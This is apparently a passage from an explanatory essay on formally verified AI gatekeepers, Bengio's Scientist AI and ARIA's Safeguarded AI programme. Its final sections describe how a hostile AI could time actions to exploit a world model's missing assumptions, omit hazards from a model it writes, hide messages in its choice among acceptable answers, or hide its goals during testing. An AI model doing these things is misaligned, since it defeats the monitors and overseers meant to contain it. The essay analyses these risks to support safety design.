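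Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in the same conservative way. The model would include a range of things each person might do, and the verifier would show that the AI's plan is safe for all of them. A wider range makes the plan safer but limits what the AI can do. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever any pedestrian did might have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

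In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a popular software-testing tool, objects that if a proof relies on a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people studied the threats directly. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he also complains that advocates discuss narrow, well-understood domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but discuss the dangers of advanced AI when explaining why it matters.

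Ammann largely accepts the first half of this complaint. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular people do, but better suited to electricity grids and supply chains. She argues that many narrow applications could together bring a large benefit, particularly if they protect critical infrastructure from attack. Her argument is plausible, but it leaves out AI systems that cause harm by persuading people.

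### Watching for failed assumptions

A system can also monitor its own assumptions. In the tank example, the water level should never rise by more than u in a minute. If it does, the world model is wrong, and a monitor can switch off the pump. The gatekeeper should leave a safety margin for this, perhaps by keeping the level below 95 cm.

Some systems, such as a self-driving car on a motorway, can't simply stop and need a backup controller that can bring them to a safe halt. Ammann describes a design in which an advanced controller may act only while a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead.

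Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if we really had a guarantee. The two-term limit answers this objection, because the proof deals with the first term and the monitor helps with the second. But monitoring comes too late if the first sign of trouble is the harm itself, and it can miss a fault in its own sensors, just as OPERA's neutrino timings could not reveal the loose cable.

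Ammann also denies that the only options are complete certainty and a rough estimate, since a proof that the risk is below some small number is still a guarantee. But Dickson had already argued that even a 1% risk is too high for a machine that could make a biological weapon, because one failure could be disastrous and attackers can keep trying. For threats like this, the second term has to be tiny, and ordinary testing can't show that it is.

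*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel's even broader worry that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that present theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. Ammann limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Goertzel's worry is therefore less pressing for an electricity grid than for a superintelligence.

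### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) relies on probabilities more than on proofs. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions. Both parts account explicitly for uncertainty. People could use the system for research or as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

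Suppose two theories fit everything scientists know about a new chemical process. One is 95% likely to be true and implies that the process is safe, while the other is 5% likely and implies a 10% chance of an explosion. The overall chance of an explosion is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% would block the process. A system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

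People who rely on the guardrail have to trust that its probabilities are well calibrated. For example, events it assigns a 1% probability should happen about 1% of the time. Checking this takes many events with known outcomes, and there have been few catastrophes. The system can also evaluate only the theories it has generated. In 1860, a system that compared every Newtonian explanation of Mercury's orbit would have given no weight to Einstein's.

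Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to the single best solution of its training problem. That should reduce calculation errors, but the answer still depends on which theories the system can express and the prior probability it assigns to each one.

They also want to prevent the system from influencing the events it predicts. An election forecast, for example, can change how people vote. The system would therefore make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. This design does not control what people do with the answers. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone can ask such a tool for the best next action, send the answer to a robot, and repeat, which makes the tool part of an agent.

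In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so its argument for safety still needs evidence from working systems.

### Safeguarded AI changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple started it, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to build an AI gatekeeper and demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

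In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized AI because general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme redirected the money to software for writing and checking world models, specifications and proofs.

ARIA then announced on its *Safeguarded AI* page that the programme would drop a planned second round of projects on physical systems and concentrate on cybersecurity. Its reasons were that secure software was urgently needed and that developers had made high-risk AI openly available. In the programme's updated plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

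ARIA's programme has moved towards software, where proofs work best, and away from the physical systems that critics consider hardest, though ARIA did not say that world models had proved too difficult. Some earlier projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Scientists would still need data to find out whether a consistent model was correct.

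ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme runs until the end of 2027. On a more recent version of the programme's page, ARIA invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. A separate team will try to break each system, which tests the assumptions as well as the code.

### What explicit theories add, and an AI's motives

An explicit world model makes oversight easier because people can read its assumptions. A regulator who sees `draw` in the tank theorem can ask what happens when it rains and require a roof. If the same predictions came from a simulator that nobody can inspect, the regulator might not find out that it ignores rain. Dalrymple and colleagues note that regulators in other dangerous industries already challenge assumptions in this way.

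But people cannot tell from a list of assumptions which ones are missing. Ammann expects specifications and assumptions to become the main things people have to trust as AI writes more of the proofs. Her programme is therefore developing tools to help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

Ammann is clear that the approach aims to contain an advanced AI, not to change its goals. The gatekeeper does not reveal those goals either. While the assumptions hold, the tank is safe whether the AI's goal is to supply a town with water or to flood it.

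An AI's motives matter when the assumptions can fail. A harmless AI would fill the tank to the brim just before a storm only by coincidence. A hostile one could read the weather forecast and do it deliberately, and every proposal would still pass the gatekeeper's check. Three thousand trials on random days would then greatly underestimate the risk. If the AI also wrote the world model, it could leave rain out of the model, as a dishonest theorist might.

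An AI could also hide messages in acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet a specification, the AI's choice among them can convey 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical problems have many good answers, so the specification would need a rule for choosing among them.

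Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the problem by training a system that has no goals. Whether the trained network has goals is an empirical question, and good behavior during testing is weak evidence that it has none, because a system with hidden goals could behave the same way.
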